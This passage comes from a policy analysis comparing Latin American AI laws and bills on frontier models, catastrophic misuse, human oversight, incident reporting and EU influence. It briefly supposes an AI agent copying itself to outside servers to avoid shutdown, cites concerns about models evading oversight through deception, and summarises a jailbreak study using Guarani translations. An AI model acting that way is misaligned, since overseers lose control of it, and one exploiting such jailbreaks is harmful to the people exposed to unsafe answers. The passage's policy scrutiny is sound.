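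When an organisation breaks the rules, ANIA first offers advice and gives it at least 60 days to fix the problem. ANIA then issues a formal notice, followed by an order to comply. It refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities. ANIA can skip these steps and take emergency measures if there is a clear and imminent risk of serious harm, but the rules don't specify what those measures may be.

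### What would this mean for a frontier developer based in El Salvador?

Suppose the foreign company from the earlier examples moves its headquarters to San Salvador and trains its next model there. The company would come under ANIA's rules because of its location, but it wouldn't have to register during training, publish a safety framework, notify anyone of the model's training compute or report serious incidents to ANIA. Once it offered a chatbot, it would also be an operator, with general duties to supervise the system and deal with problems.

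The company would probably register voluntarily to get the liability protection. If criminals then used its model to break into a Salvadoran hospital's network and the hospital sued, the case would depend on whether the company had made "reasonable efforts". ANIA defines these as proportionate and commercially viable measures that a prudent company in the industry would take, given its resources and the state of the technology.

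The hospital could argue that a prudent frontier developer tests its models for hacking ability, as companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to do. If the court accepted this, the liability rule would give frontier developers in El Salvador a strong reason to follow European practice, although no Salvadoran rule requires such tests.

The company could reply that it held a recognised certificate. ANIA presumes that a company certified under certain international standards complies with the corresponding obligations. One is ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI and doesn't test whether a particular model can hack. The list also includes the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, although NIST doesn't certify companies under it. ANIA's rules explicitly allow others to rebut the presumption for standards it adds later. It's less clear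 that they can do so for the original list, so a certificate might protect the company very well.

The shield covers misuse by third parties. It wouldn't obviously protect the company if its own AI agent shut down the hospital's network without being told to. If the hospital were in another country, the shield also wouldn't bind that country's courts.

One of the law's safeguards forbids restrictive licence conditions on models and their weights that limit innovation, competition or research. This could cause problems for frontier developers. For example, if a licence forbade users from removing a model's safety training, a user could challenge this as a restriction on research. ANIA's rules reduce the risk by recognising proprietary licences and "reasonable" restrictions on use, but a court would give the law more weight than an agency's rules if they conflicted.

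### ANIA in 2026

ANIA's director resigned in mid-2026 to take another post, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Under the law, a deputy chosen by the president takes over. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that in August the agency was operating but still had no website. The lack of a website makes it harder for developers to find out which standards and guidance apply to them.

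In September, El Salvador's legislature gave ANIA a larger role in promoting AI. Alegria (2026) reported in *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* that the legislature approved special rules for "national projects" in AI and robotics, which can include research and data centres. The projects can award contracts directly under certain conditions, and ANIA decides which ones qualify. The agency may therefore have to supervise projects that it selected and coordinates. An official who promoted a new data centre as a national priority might be reluctant to question the safety of a model trained there.

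### Colombia's lapsed bill

Colombia's Congress let its AI bill lapse without a debate or a vote, according to *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (Lozano, 2026). The science ministry had introduced a bill in July 2025, under President Gustavo Petro. A Colombian bill lapses if it doesn't get its first debate before the legislative year ends on 20 June, so it probably lapsed then.

Lozano calls the lapsed bill the only one that sought to set rules for AI in Colombia. This can be true only of comprehensive bills, since Colombian legislators had introduced several other AI initiatives.

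Under the bill's risk tiers, a chatbot built on a frontier model would probably have faced only light transparency duties. Published accounts focus on these tiers, and it's unclear whether the bill defined general-purpose models or systemic risk.

The government of Abelardo de la Espriella, which took office in August 2026, has AI regulation on its agenda. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported that month that the matter was before Congress, and described it as a choice between more controls and more innovation. No new legislation appears to have passed by early December.

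### Costa Rica and the smaller debates

Costa Rica has a more developed bill, number 24.484, the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)* (2025). The legislature's science and technology committee approved a substitute version on 23 October 2025. The bill adopts technological neutrality, tying duties to how people use AI and the risks involved rather than to particular models. It does not appear to have become law.

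Technological neutrality has advantages for a small country. Legislators don't have to choose a compute threshold or update it as models improve, and a company can't avoid the law by changing the technology in its product. But if Costa Rica wanted developers to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, legislators would have to make an exception to neutrality, the bill's basic principle.

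Several deputies proposed a second Costa Rican bill, number 25.408, in February. The Asamblea Legislativa's *Ley para la promoción de tecnologías digitales emergentes para el desarrollo* (2026) is meant to promote technology, and it opens with the argument that technological change, from stone tools to modern AI, has shaped economic, cultural and political development. This suggests an aim closer to El Salvador's law than to European rules, and there is no sign that the bill would regulate frontier models.

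The debate is at an earlier stage in Ecuador, Panama, Paraguay, Uruguay, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic. None of the six appears to have passed a general AI law or advanced a bill with specific rules for general-purpose models.

In 2025, Ecuador's government published a digital transformation policy that treats AI as essential to sustainable development, but such a policy doesn't bind developers.

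### The texts compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Unclear" means published accounts don't settle the point. The counts of initiatives come from the survey by Fernández de Córdova and colleagues, which didn't cover the Dominican Republic.

| Country | Instrument | Status and date | General-purpose models defined? | Duties for their developers? | Systemic risk named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
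| Peru | Law 31814 (2023) and regulation (2025) | In force; regulation since 22 January 2026, with deadlines to September 2029 | No | Only duties that apply to AI developers generally | No |
| El Salvador | AI promotion law and ANIA rules (both 2025) | In force; law amended July 2025 | Named but not defined; generative models defined | Reasonable efforts and initial documentation; no registration merely for offering a model | No |
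| Colombia | AI bill (2025) | Lapsed, as reported in October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Costa Rica | Bill 24.484 | Pending; committee text of 23 October 2025 | Unclear | Duties follow uses and risks, not models | Unclear |
| Costa Rica | Bill 25.408 | Pending; text of February 2026 | Unclear | None apparent | Unclear |
| Ecuador | Four initiatives | No general law known; count of September 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
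| Panama | Two initiatives | No general law known; count of September 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
| Paraguay | Two initiatives | No general law known; count of September 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
| Venezuela | One initiative | No general law known; count of September 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
| Uruguay | No bill in the September 2025 count | No general law known | None known | None known | None known |
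| Dominican Republic | No advanced bill known | No general law known | None known | None known | None known |

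## Does any Latin American text address catastrophic misuse or loss of control?

No Latin American AI law or leading bill appears to mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI systems that escape human control. The closest provisions are bans on autonomous weapons in Brazil and Peru, and human oversight rules that mostly cover high-risk uses. None of the texts appears to require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, though Brazil's bill would let regulators suspend a model afterwards.

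The table is current as of early December 2026. "None reported" means that press accounts mention no such provision, which is weaker evidence than its absence from the legal text.

| Text | Weapons or loss of control mentioned? | Tests for dangerous capabilities? | Power to stop or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senate text of December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | No | Suspension and preventive orders |
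| Chile, bill of May 2024 | No | No | The company must withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules |
| Chile, amendment of 4 December 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Peru, regulation of September 2025 | Lethal autonomous capabilities in civilian settings | No | No; the regulator refers breaches to other bodies |
| El Salvador, law and ANIA rules of 2025 | None known | No | Emergency measures, which the rules do not define |
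| Colombia, bill of 2025 (lapsed) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mexico, Senate draft of April 2026 | Autonomous systems that can seriously harm people | None reported | Suspension or closure of a service |
| Argentina, bills before Congress in September 2025 | None known | None known | None known |

### Autonomous weapons and the defence exemptions

Brazil's AI bill has the clearest ban, which covers autonomous weapons. Article 13 of the Senado Federal's draft of 3 December 2024 forbids anyone to develop, deploy or use AI in these weapons, which the draft defines as systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The committee revised the draft again before approving it two days later, but Brasil de Fato reported that the bill the full Senate approved on 10 December included the ban.

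The Senate committee's preliminary text, from the first half of 2024, was weaker. It banned only some of these weapons, such as those without meaningful human control, and it covered deployment and use but not development. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, and its partners called this "surprisingly permissive".

But the whole bill excludes systems developed and used "única e exclusivamente" (solely and exclusively) for national defence. The ban would therefore stop a police force from using a drone that chooses whom to shoot, or a mining company from guarding a site with one, but it would not stop the army. A Brazilian company building such drones for export is a harder case, because another country's defence is not clearly "national defence".

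Because of the word "exclusively", the developer of a general-purpose chatbot with millions of civilian users would remain subject to the law even if the army adapted the chatbot for targeting. The developer would also have to take measures against the use of its model in autonomous weapons. The bill doesn't make clear whether it would have to refuse the Brazilian army as a customer.

Data Privacy Brasil wants the exemption to require respect for due process and the law's principles, as Brazil's data protection law does for defence. It worries that the military could otherwise develop AI without limits or accountability. With that change, a court could ask whether a person had been in charge of a military system, because human oversight is one of the bill's principles, but the ban itself would still not bind the army.

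Chile's *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) has a looser exemption, which covers national defence systems even if defence isn't their only purpose. The defence ministry would list the exempt systems in a confidential resolution, so outsiders could not check whether it had included a general-purpose model. The bill's list of banned systems doesn't mention weapons, even for police use. Peru bans lethal autonomous capabilities only in civilian settings, which leaves its armed forces in much the same position as Brazil's.

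Brazilian regulators would probably need Congress to extend the list of banned uses to, say, software for designing pathogens. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) interprets Article 13 as allowing additions to the list but not removals. The text gives this interpretation little support, because Article 15 explicitly lets regulators add to the list of high-risk uses and no provision lets them do the same for banned uses.

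### Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

Brazil's draft treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety device in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control or water and electricity networks. The system must also decide the outcome, and there must be a relevant risk of physical harm and interrupted services. This could cover software that decides when to cut power to an overloaded line. It would not cover a chatbot that helps an attacker shut down the electricity network, because nobody uses the chatbot to run the network.

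Peru's high-risk category for managing critical assets has the same limit. Both rules protect against failures in a utility's own AI, which are a real danger, but a large cyberattack is more likely to come from an AI system the utility doesn't operate.

The definition of autonomous weapons in Brazil's draft might cover some AI cyberattacks. It depends on what a system can do and isn't limited to physical weapons. An AI agent that finds vulnerable computers and breaks into them by itself could meet the definition, because it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A judge would probably keep to the usual meaning of "weapon", since the debate was about weapons such as armed drones. But if the ANPD took the wider view, developers would have to take measures against this use of their agents, and Brazil would have a rule on AI cyberattacks that Congress didn't set out to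 write.

Regulators could also use the criteria for adding high-risk uses, which include how reversible the harm is and how much systemic damage a system could do to cybersecurity. Late in the process, at the committee meeting on 5 December 2024, rapporteur Eduardo Gomes deleted the criterion on risks to the democratic process, political pluralism, free expression and the integrity of information, according to the Senado Federal minutes. That criterion was the most direct way for Brazilian regulators to address large-scale manipulation, one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

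### Human oversight

Rules on human oversight come closest to addressing loss of control. Under Article 8 of Brazil's draft, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand it, make decisions and intervene. They must also prioritize managing irreversible effects. The article covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.

A company need not provide human oversight if it proves that this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then adopt effective alternatives. This exception is sensible for a fraud filter that checks thousands of payments a second. It is still worrying, because the harder a system is for people to follow, the easier it is to prove that oversight is impossible and the more likely people are to lose control of the system. Much would depend on how strictly regulators defined an "effective" alternative.

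Chile's 2024 bill has no such exception. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that technically trained people can supervise them, in proportion to the risk. Peru requires that trained staff be able to stop or overrule a system that makes important decisions in areas such as health and justice.

These rules would all help a patient whom a hospital's software had wrongly sent to the back of the queue. They would do much less if an AI agent that a company used to write ordinary business software copied itself to outside servers to avoid being switched off. Writing business software isn't on Brazil's high-risk list, so Article 8 would not have required anyone to supervise the agent. Chile's general principle that humans should be able to control AI would apply, but that bill sets no penalty for breaking a principle.

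### Tests before release and the power to stop a model

Brazil's Senate text lets developers choose which tests to run and document, so a developer could test its model for racial bias without testing whether it can help someone make a weapon. However, Article 18 of the 3 December draft requires developers of high-risk systems to test for "appropriate levels of security". A regulator might interpret that to include dangerous capabilities, but only for systems already classified as high-risk.

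Article 50 of the same draft lets the authorities suspend the development, supply or operation of a system once they find an infringement. The suspension can be partial or total, and temporary or permanent. The authorities must at least fine anyone who develops, supplies or uses a banned system, and a company must also suspend some or all of its activities.

The ANPD could take preventive measures before finishing a case, or even before opening one, if it has well-founded fears that a company could cause harm that is irreparable or difficult to repair. A model that helps people make biological weapons would seem to qualify. But because of the bill's research exemption, a company could argue that the ANPD has no authority over an unreleased model. The power is therefore much more useful for withdrawing a model than for preventing its release.

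In Chile's 2024 bill, the clearest power to stop a system before release is in the section on regulatory sandboxes. A public body running a sandbox could suspend a test, even permanently, if the company failed to reduce a significant risk to health, safety or democracy. But joining a sandbox is voluntary, so a company that expected its model to fail could release it without joining one.

### A model that helps someone make a biological weapon

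Suppose a large foreign company releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, above both the European and Californian thresholds. It offers the model throughout Latin America as a chatbot and through an API. Three months later, its own testers find that the model can guide a biology student through producing a dangerous virus and correct the student's mistakes. As far as the company knows, nobody has used it for this.

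The case is realistic. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give beginners this kind of help.

| Where | Whom must the company tell? | How fast? | What can the authority order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (Senate text) | Probably the ANPD, and companies that build on the model | Immediately if Article 25 applies; under Article 42, by a deadline not yet set | Mitigation, preventive measures, suspension |
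| Chile (2024 bill) | Nobody; reporting is optional | 72 hours, but only to people an incident affects | Information and fines |
| Peru | No specific duty known | No deadline known | Information; it can also send alerts |
| El Salvador | Nobody under ANIA's rules | No deadline | Undefined emergency measures |
| Mexico (Senate draft) | No duty reported | No deadline reported | Suspension or closure, if the company committed an infraction |
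| Colombia and Argentina | No AI-specific duty in force | No deadline | No AI-specific power |
| EU | The AI Office, if the company signed the Code of Practice | When it updates its report on the model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Nobody until harm occurs | After harm, 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No withdrawal; the state can seek fines in court |

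California's SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". For weapons, this means harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk, so a worrying test result doesn't count. After such a result, the company would still have to follow its own safety framework and could no longer truthfully claim that the model was safe. Each violation could cost it up to $1 million.

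The EU also defines a serious incident by the harm it has caused. But a company that signed the Code of Practice must revise its risk assessment and send the new version to the AI Office when it learns that a model is more dangerous than it thought. The Commission can then order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Brazil's wording could apply earlier than either, because its incident rule, Article 42, covers a "risk" to life and doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The duty of immediate notice in Article 25 could also apply, since such a virus threatens the right to life. The company would have two good objections: a test result is arguably not an "incident", and Article 25 is in the section on high-risk systems. Moving the immediate-notice rule into the section on general-purpose models would let the Chamber remove the second objection without creating a new kind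 of duty.

Chile's bill also covers incidents that "could" cause death. But it requires an incident or a malfunction, and a model that answers a question accurately is arguably working as designed. The data protection agency could demand information, but its listed powers don't include ordering a withdrawal. The bill's penalties cover banned systems, the high-risk rules and the limited-risk transparency rules, but failing to withdraw a dangerous system is not a separate infraction. The largest fine is 20,000 monthly tax units, or roughly $1.5 million.

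Ordinary consumer law may address these risks more firmly than any of these bills. Brazil's 1990 consumer code requires suppliers that discover a danger in a product or service already on the market to tell the authorities and the public immediately. Argentina's consumer regulations have imposed a similar duty since 1994, and Chile's consumer law requires companies to inform the authorities without delay of unforeseen dangers to health. Legislators wrote these rules for things like faulty brakes, which endanger the buyer, so an AI company could object that its model endangers other people rather than the user. Still, a consumer authority could argue today that these duties cover AI models.

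The recipient would also need to understand the warning. A data protection authority has little reason to employ virologists, so the company's report would be of little use unless the authority quickly passed it to people who work on disease outbreaks and biosecurity.

### What governments have signed abroad

Several Latin American governments have formally recognised these dangers at the series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.

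| Commitment or body | Latin American participants |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Brazil, Chile |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chile, Mexico |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay |
| Expert panel of the first International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico |
| International network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | None among the founding members |
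| Council of Europe convention on AI | Uruguay signed in September 2025; Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also took part in the negotiations |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The Seoul ministerial statement was more specific, recognising severe risks from models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The Paris statement, which like the other two is not binding, put more emphasis on access, sustainability and development.

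Chile's government introduced its AI bill two weeks before the Seoul summit, so the original text could not have reflected the summit statement. Deputies had until October 2025 to add something about the risks their government had acknowledged, but apparently did not. Mexico's Senate draft came almost two years after Seoul, and El Cronista's account of it includes neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control.

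The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Brazil, Chile and Mexico each nominated an expert to its advisory panel, so each has someone to consult. The network of safety institutes would offer more practical help, because its members test models and compare methods, but a Latin American government would first need a body able to take part.

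The Council of Europe convention requires governments to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence, as Brazil's and Chile's bills do.

Latin American countries have pushed for much stricter rules in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty in 2018, and the Brazilian diplomat Flávio Damico later chaired the talks in Geneva. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations. That year Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Uruguay were among the sponsors of a draft protocol.

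There is a reasonable explanation for the defence exemptions in national laws, though they look odd in light of this. A country that gives up autonomous weapons alone gains little protection from its neighbours' weapons, whereas a treaty would bind them all. Governments that leave military AI out of their national laws are therefore relying heavily on the UN talks to produce a treaty.

### Should the region deal with present harms first?

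Many people working on AI policy in Latin America want legislators to focus on harms that are already happening. In their 2024 submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its partners described violations already committed against marginalised people in Brazil and asked senators to address police use of facial recognition. They also listed autonomous weapons, but as part of the same concern about state violence. Senators had similar priorities. They proposed nearly fifty more amendments after the version of 28 November 2024, and Gomes described none of them as dealing with mass-casualty weapons or loss of control.

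There are reasonable arguments for this order of priorities. A false match by a police camera can already put an innocent person in jail, and campaigners can show a judge who was harmed and how. Latin American companies don't train frontier models, so the governments of developers' home countries can do more about these models. Regulators have few staff, and anyone assigned to biological weapons can't handle complaints about police cameras or welfare decisions. Some critics also suspect that AI companies talk about distant catastrophes to distract from what their products do now.

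Groups that work on catastrophic risk argue that the region would suffer badly from a disaster that began elsewhere. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works mainly in Spanish, wants governments to include such risks in their existing disaster-preparedness systems. Smaller groups, such as the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub and Brazil's Condor Initiative, mainly train students and researchers, which would eventually help with the shortage of experts.

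Recent history supports this reply. Peru recorded the highest Covid-19 death rate in the world, although the pandemic began on another continent. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in May 2022 after criminals attacked the computer systems of its finance ministry and other public bodies. Neither disaster involved a frontier model, but a model that made epidemics or large cyberattacks easier to cause would add to dangers that Latin Americans already know.

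The shortage of staff is a good reason not to build a large national testing institute for frontier models, but a weak reason to leave these models out of the law, because very few companies make them. Requiring those companies to send Latin American regulators the safety reports they already write for Europe or California would take little of anyone's time. The power to suspend a dangerous system would also serve both camps, since an authority could use it against a biased police camera or a model that helps with weapons.

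Foreign regulators may also neglect some safety testing. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. When they asked in Guarani, which most Paraguayans speak, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, compared with about 1% in English. Newer models have stronger safeguards, so these figures are out of date. But a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has little reason to check how well those safeguards work in Guarani or Quechua, and a university in Asunción or Lima could do so fairly cheaply.

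## How much is borrowed from Europe, how much from the United States, and what is the region's own?

Latin American legislators have widely copied the EU's use-based risk tiers, but only Brazil has adapted much of the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. None of the region's main texts appears to include California's duties for frontier developers. The region's own additions mostly concern individual rights, payment for authors and the sexual abuse of women and children. The United States has put heavy trade pressure on Brazil, but there is no public evidence that it has changed the AI bill.

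### How European rules spread

The "Brussels effect" is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's ability to set rules for other countries without negotiating with them. Almada and Radu (2024), in *Brussels Side-Effect*, describe two mechanisms. Companies may follow strict EU rules everywhere because they want access to the European market (the de facto effect), and other governments may model their own laws on the EU's (the de jure effect).

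The de facto effect is strongest when a company can't easily make a separate version for Europe. This is often true of general-purpose models, because training a second one is very expensive. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities because of EU rules, Brazilians who use the same model benefit too. But a hiring tool that a company in São Paulo sells only to Brazilian employers is not covered by EU law. Latin American countries therefore need their own rules on local products more than they need a copy of the EU's rules on models.

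But they can't fully rely on this effect. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models excluded users based in the EU, while people elsewhere could download them. A developer can also give European authorities a safety report without sending it to anyone in Latin America.

The de jure effect is harder to prove because similar laws may have a common source. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that many countries adopted rules like those in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but some scholars credit an earlier Council of Europe convention. Latin American AI bills raise the same problem, since a transparency principle might come from the OECD or UNESCO. Four risk tiers with the EU's names are much better evidence of copying from the EU, because neither organisation's principles contain them.

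### What researchers have found

In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) found frequent "regulatory mimicry", in which bills repeat the language of the EU, UNESCO and the OECD without adapting it to local law or institutions. The study covered 77 AI regulations and bills from 11 countries, with a closer analysis of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. Smart searched the congresses' databases for the term "artificial intelligence" up to 21 January 2025 and recorded each bill's language, sponsors, and provisions on rights and the environment.

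The finding is credible for vocabulary but has limits. Smart read most bills as first introduced, so the general comparison misses later changes. The study also found only 14 bills in Brazil, whereas Silva and Garcia counted 94. Smart doesn't list general-purpose models among the variables, so the study can't show whether legislators copied the EU's chapter on them.

*The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and Da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) compares the region's proposals with the EU AI Act, focusing on who would enforce them. Its table lists 14 initiatives from Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Colombia and Ecuador. It describes four as general frameworks with risk tiers like the EU's, one from each country except Uruguay. The others are narrower or less detailed. Uruguay's, for example, would only require companies to label AI systems.

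Saverino and colleagues expect AI laws to develop the way the region's newer data protection laws did, with a broad European framework that each country adapts to its budget and institutions. No country they studied had passed a law as comprehensive as the EU's, and they suggest two reasons: the EU Act depends on specifically European institutions, and governments that hope AI will bring growth may hesitate to restrict it.

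Other writers doubt that the EU has much influence. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that the AI Act has few imitators and names Peru and Brazil among the exceptions. It credits Peru with two AI laws that echo the European model, but this overstates the resemblance. One law deals only with AI in consular services, and Peru's European-style tiers are in its 2025 regulation rather than in either law.

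Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (2025) also thought EU-style regulation was unlikely to take root. Their prediction has held up fairly well, since Brazil's and Chile's bills are still pending. Because the prediction is about which laws pass and Smart's finding is about what legislators propose, both can be right if legislators often copy Europe in their bills but rarely pass them.

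### Feature by feature

The table covers the main texts as of early December 2026. "Chile" means the 2024 bill, and "Brazil" means the Senate text unless the table specifies another version.

| Feature and origin | Who took it over | Who changed it | Who left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based risk tiers (EU) | Chile; bills in Argentina, Colombia and Ecuador | Brazil and Peru, with three levels | El Salvador; apparently Chile's amendment of December 2026 |
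| Prohibited uses (EU) | Chile | Brazil and Peru, which add autonomous weapons | El Salvador (none known) |
| Duties for general-purpose models (EU) | Nobody in full | Brazil; El Salvador, with initial documentation only | Chile, Peru |
| Compute thresholds (EU, California, New York) | Nobody | Nobody | Brazil, Chile, Peru, El Salvador; none reported in Mexico's Senate draft |
| Codes of practice (EU) | Nobody | Brazil, where companies would write them | None known in Chile or Peru |
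| Published safety frameworks (California, New York) | Nobody | Peru requires internal policies but not publication | Brazil, Chile, El Salvador; none reported in Mexico's Senate draft |
| Whistleblower protection (EU, California) | None known | An earlier Brazilian version allows anonymous complaints | None known in Chile, Peru or El Salvador |
| Regulatory sandboxes (EU) | Brazil, Chile, Peru, some Argentine bills | El Salvador, which shields researchers from liability instead | None reported in Mexico's Senate draft |

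Sandboxes are popular because governments can present them as supervision, while companies get more freedom to experiment. Even Amunátegui and colleagues, who criticise most of the Chilean bill's design, count its sandboxes among its strengths.

Brazil's channel for anonymous complaints is a weak substitute for whistleblower protection. Saverino and colleagues describe it as one of the coordinating authority's powers in the version they analysed. If only five people at a company know about a failed safety test, their employer may easily guess who complained. California's law forbids companies from punishing employees who make such complaints, and the EU extends its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act.

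The omission of published safety frameworks is harder to attribute to ignorance of US law, since Amunátegui and colleagues mention California's law and note that it will apply to more than half of the most important AI companies. El Salvador has instead borrowed a voluntary American standard by recognising NIST's AI risk framework.

### Does timing explain the missing rules for models?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had risk tiers but no chapter on general-purpose models, so anyone who used it as a template would have copied only the tiers. The European Parliament approved the final Act, including the chapter on models, in March 2024. The dates in the next table can be used to check this explanation.

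| Text | Date | Risk tiers? | Duties for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, deputies' motion | April 2023 | Yes | None known |
| Brazil, bill as introduced | May 2023 | Yes | Only a rule on assessing their intended uses |
| Argentina, Senate bill 1743/2023 | August 2023 | Yes | None known |
| Chile, government bill | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Ecuador, general AI bill | June 2024 | Yes | None known |
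| Colombia, bill 154/2024 | 2024 | Yes | None known |
| Brazil, Senate text | December 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| El Salvador, ANIA rules | August 2025 | No | Initial documentation |
| Peru, regulation | September 2025 | Yes | No |

Timing is a good explanation for the three texts of 2023, and it fits Brazil's history, because senators added a full section on general-purpose systems after the EU had settled its own. It explains less well the texts with risk tiers that Chile, Ecuador, Colombia and Peru produced after March 2024. None of the four is known to include duties for general-purpose models. Their drafters may have started from older material, but they had time to add such duties.

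Chile's case suggests a different reason. *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor* (Azuaje Pirela, 2025) compares earlier versions of the bill with the one that deputies sent to the Senate in October 2025. An earlier Article 10 would have required AI companies to give rights holders access to all the data used to train a system, with allowances for cost and technical limits. This resembles the EU's requirement for a training-data summary for general-purpose models, but goes much further. The version sent to the Senate no longer contained this requirement.

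Chilean legislators considered at least one duty close to those in the European chapter on general-purpose models, but removed it from the bill. It would have required companies to disclose how they trained their models. Legislators also removed a copyright exception for large-scale data analysis, which would have helped companies train models.

Existing law is another likely reason. Latin American countries already had data protection rules about automated decisions, so legislators could easily extend familiar ideas to credit scoring or hiring tools. Rules for models need people who can judge whether a test of hacking ability is sound. The tiers are also easier to defend to voters, who may have been refused a loan by an automated system but probably haven't met anyone harmed by a frontier model.

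On the available evidence, the region copied the EU AI Act's risk tiers more readily than its chapter on general-purpose models. El Salvador is a partial exception, since its rules use the term "general-purpose AI model" without adopting the tiers. Timing probably explains this pattern in the early bills, while a wish to limit companies' duties and a lack of expertise better explain it in the later ones.

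### What the region adds

Brazil's bill makes the rights of people affected by AI one of its three pillars, alongside risk tiers and duties for companies, according to Saverino and colleagues. The version introduced in 2023 includes rights to know when a company is using AI, to get an explanation and to contest a decision. The EU AI Act also has a right to an explanation but gives individual rights a smaller role.

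These rights are partly borrowed from Europe. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, and Chile's 2024 law adds a right to human intervention. Both laws draw heavily on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ecuador and Uruguay have related rights, and Uruguay's date from 2008, before the GDPR. Brazil's AI bill extends such rights to AI more fully than the EU AI Act does.

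Researchers disagree about how well the rights survived in the Senate. Smart argues that senators weakened them or merged them into companies' general obligations. Data Privacy Brasil, in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, judges that the text "remains protective of fundamental rights". Smart starts from the bill's original form, while Data Privacy Brasil compares the versions of November and December 2024. The rights could therefore have been weakened since 2023 and still have survived the last round of amendments.

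Brazil's Senate text would make AI companies pay for the copyrighted works they use, which could benefit news publishers, musicians and novelists. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright opt-outs but gives authors no comparable right to payment. US technology companies have fought this Brazilian addition harder than any other, as the trade dispute shows.

Labour protection is a regional concern, but the leading texts contain little of it. Brazilian senators considered measures on mass dismissals and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Data Privacy Brasil reports that Gomes, the rapporteur, removed them on 28 November 2024 in response to requests from the CNI, Brazil's industry confederation. In Colombia, bill 130/2023 sought to protect job stability as companies adopted AI, but it did not become law.

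**Racial and indigenous equality.** Brazil's 2023 bill defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that can disadvantage a particular group. The wording closely follows the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil. The definition would cover a hiring tool that never asks about race but rejects applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. Protection for indigenous peoples is much weaker. Smart finds that Brazilian bills don't systematically address unequal effects on historically marginalised groups, and none of the leading texts appears to require developers to consult indigenous communities before training models on their languages.

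Smart considers measures on violence against women one of the region's most distinctive contributions. Brazil's Law 15.123, enacted in April 2025, increases the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. Argentina, Chile and Peru have bills on sexual deepfakes or related abuse. Smart contrasts these measures with laws in richer countries, but the difference is smaller than it seems, because a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and the United States passed a federal law against such deepfakes in May 2025. The region is more unusual in treating violence against women as a central part of AI policy.

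Latin American governments worried about depending on foreign technology long before AI. Smart quotes Chilean president Salvador Allende, who in 1972 urged developing countries to choose technology according to their own needs. The concern has new force because 109 of the foundation models released in 2023 came from the United States and 20 from China, according to figures Smart cites. Yet technological sovereignty appears mostly in strategies and speeches. A country could write it into law by requiring foreign developers to share their test results, but legislators have more often proposed funds and computing centres.

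Environmental rules are more developed in some texts than in others. Chile's 2024 bill counts environmental damage among the harms that can make a system high-risk. Brazil's separate data-centre bill, PL 3018/2024, would require energy audits and emissions reports. Only two of the 14 Argentine bills in Smart's study mention the environment, and neither gives companies a concrete duty.

### Tariffs on Brazil

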